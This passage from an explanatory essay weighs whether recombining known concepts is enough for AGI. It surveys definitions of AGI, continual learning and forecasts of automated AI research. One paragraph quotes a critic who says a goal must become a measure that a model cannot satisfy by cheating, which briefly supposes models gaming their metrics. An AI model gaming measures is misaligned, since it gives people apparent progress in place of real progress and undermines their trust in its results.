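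A growing collection of notes also creates a search problem. DreamCoder had to retrain the neural network that picked functions from its growing library. A language model may not need this, because it can read notes in ordinary language and pick out the relevant ones. It still needs a way to identify and discard notes that are out of date. OpenAI had spent much of the year writing "skills", instructions that show its models how to do things at the company, and Brockman said that a number of them now make Astra perform worse, because it finds better methods when it doesn't follow them.

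Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, doubts that fixed weights will be enough. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes his view that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so an agent's approximate picture of it needs constant updating. Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an existing algorithm. He and Javed have a stake in this claim because they have founded a company to build agents that learn continuously. The claim will be easier to judge when such agents exist.

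Retention also matters for forming new concepts. If conceptual change consists of many short episodes of reasoning, a machine that can manage every episode but loses the results would never complete the change. But machines could benefit more from retention than people do. Patel argues that copies of a model could each learn a different job and then pool what they had learned (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). Such a system might become superintelligent without further advances in its algorithms.

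### Finding goals and problems

ARC Prize lists goal-setting among the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests, and Astra worked out how to win the games. But the designers had put a goal in every game, so Astra didn't have to decide what was worth pursuing.

Toby Ord sees "very little evidence" that current AI systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields in mathematics. Patel quotes this in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) and replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. Ord and Patel can both be right, since machines can accomplish a lot without abilities that mathematicians have and machines don't yet seem to. Whether those abilities or the results achieved without them matter more for AGI depends on what the term means.

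### Three definitions

| Definition | AGI is a system that | Would recombination be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize | can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently | Only if recombination can reach everything people learn |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | matches a well-educated adult's cognitive abilities | Possibly, with good perception and long-term memory |
| OpenAI's charter | outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Probably, if it can also learn on the job |

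The word "any" makes ARC Prize's definition of AGI very demanding, because a single skill that people can learn and the machine can't would refute a claim of AGI. If Carey is right about counting or density, the machine would also have to reach concepts that go beyond its starting ones, unless it started with richer components than children do. And it would have to learn from as little experience as a person does, which a high score on one kind of game can't show. ARC Prize called Astra "meaningful progress towards generalisation" but said it was not claiming the model was AGI.

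In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a definition of AGI that requires a system to match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", as quoted by Roytburg. They used the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model of human abilities to divide this into ten areas, each worth 10%, including reasoning about new problems and storing long-term memories. A system that scored zero for memory storage and full marks for everything else, including reasoning, would get 90% and still not qualify. They considered memory storage a particularly serious weakness of the models available in 2025.

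This definition may call for fewer new concepts than ARC Prize's. It relies on the kinds of tests that psychologists give people, which mostly require new arrangements of familiar ideas. A system that could never replace one theory with another might pass, as many well-educated adults would.

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten tasks to make the standard more concrete, and said that completing eight would be strong evidence of generality. One is to master a new video game within hours, which is close to what Astra did with the ARC games. Another is to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks describe something more like superintelligence, and few educated adults could write that screenplay.

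OpenAI's charter defines AGI by output rather than abilities. Most paid work applies existing concepts to new cases. An accountant with an unusual client has to combine rules in a new way but doesn't need a new concept of number. If only 5% of valuable work required new concepts, a machine that could never form them might still outperform people at the other 95% and meet the definition. Recombination could then be enough for AGI, even if intelligence involves more than recombination.

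The machine would still have to do the work reliably and learn how each workplace operates. Patel has argued for a year and a half that models' lack of basic learning abilities limits their productivity, and he considers current AI worse than people at almost everything the economy needs. By his estimate, information technology is only 1% of the economy, and the well-defined programming tasks that AI does best are a small part of that. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objects that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward, so the threshold could move without any change in the machine.

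Halperin looks for signs that investors expect AGI in real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation. He expects each extra percentage point of economic growth to raise them by roughly a point, so if investors foresaw growth of 10% a year, real rates should be near 10%. Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, and Halperin attributes some of the rise to spending on AI, but he considers it much smaller than the boldest forecasts imply. He also cites a paper by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US Treasury yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average around major model releases. This is evidence that investors don't expect AI to transform the economy soon, but they could be wrong, and it isn't evidence about how the models reason.

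### Could recombination supply what is missing?

AGI could be near even if no machine satisfies all four premises today. A machine might only need to be good enough at AI research to build a successor that satisfies them. This is roughly why Patel changed his mind in November 2026. Earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

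Patel still calls GPT-6 "narrow intelligence". He argues that AI research rewards what current models do well. In mathematics, these models have made discoveries through great persistence and by connecting ideas from different fields. Mathematicians also want new theories, whereas AI companies mainly want methods that make models better, and Patel thinks deep learning has needed little new theory in the past decade and a half. His example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, published in 2017. Many researchers had already recognised the value of attention, its central mechanism, and Patel's friend Sholto Douglas believes someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

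Evidence also suggests that AI already speeds up this research. METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent three months inside Anthropic. It concluded that progress there on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year before, and that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

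The critic Cindy Wu replied that improving a score is the easy part. Someone first has to turn a vague goal into a measure that a model can't satisfy by cheating, which is close to the problem of finding good questions. Patel answered that good measures already exist. A company can measure how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters a new video game, or whether a model trained only on texts up to 1700 can work out general relativity. People devised these measures, so his answer works if those measures remain good enough.

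His forecast also depends on whether recombination can produce the missing abilities. If continual learning requires only a new arrangement of known methods, as the transformer perhaps did, automated researchers might find it quickly. If it requires a concept that nobody has yet, they could improve everything else and still not achieve continual learning. Epoch AI's study is a reason for caution because the two models it tested recovered only a small part of a human invention's benefit, although newer models may do better.

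Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical about the speed of such a process. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives a median estimate of 2040 for full automation and a 10% to 20% chance that AI will rapidly improve itself through software alone within three years. In that scenario, AI systems keep finding much better uses for a fixed supply of computers and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Erdil doesn't think there is enough evidence that this could continue over many orders of magnitude. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of this scenario above 50%, and expects automated research to remove limitations such as models' need for large amounts of data.

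The speed of AI progress could depend heavily on how quickly improvements get harder to find, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose AI does all the research, a system that is twice as efficient works twice as fast, and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes four and a half months, the third less than three and a half, and the first ten take under two years in total. If each takes three times as much work as the one before, the second takes nine months and the first ten take about 57 years. The faster case is more likely if researchers have barely begun to combine known methods, and the slower case is more likely if most of the good combinations have already been found or testing them requires more computers.

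Erdil's timeline for full automation has become much shorter. In an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Erdil defended a forecast of about 30 years for automating everything people can do remotely. Erdil expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on Steam, the online games store, but still thinks full automation will probably take more than a decade after that.
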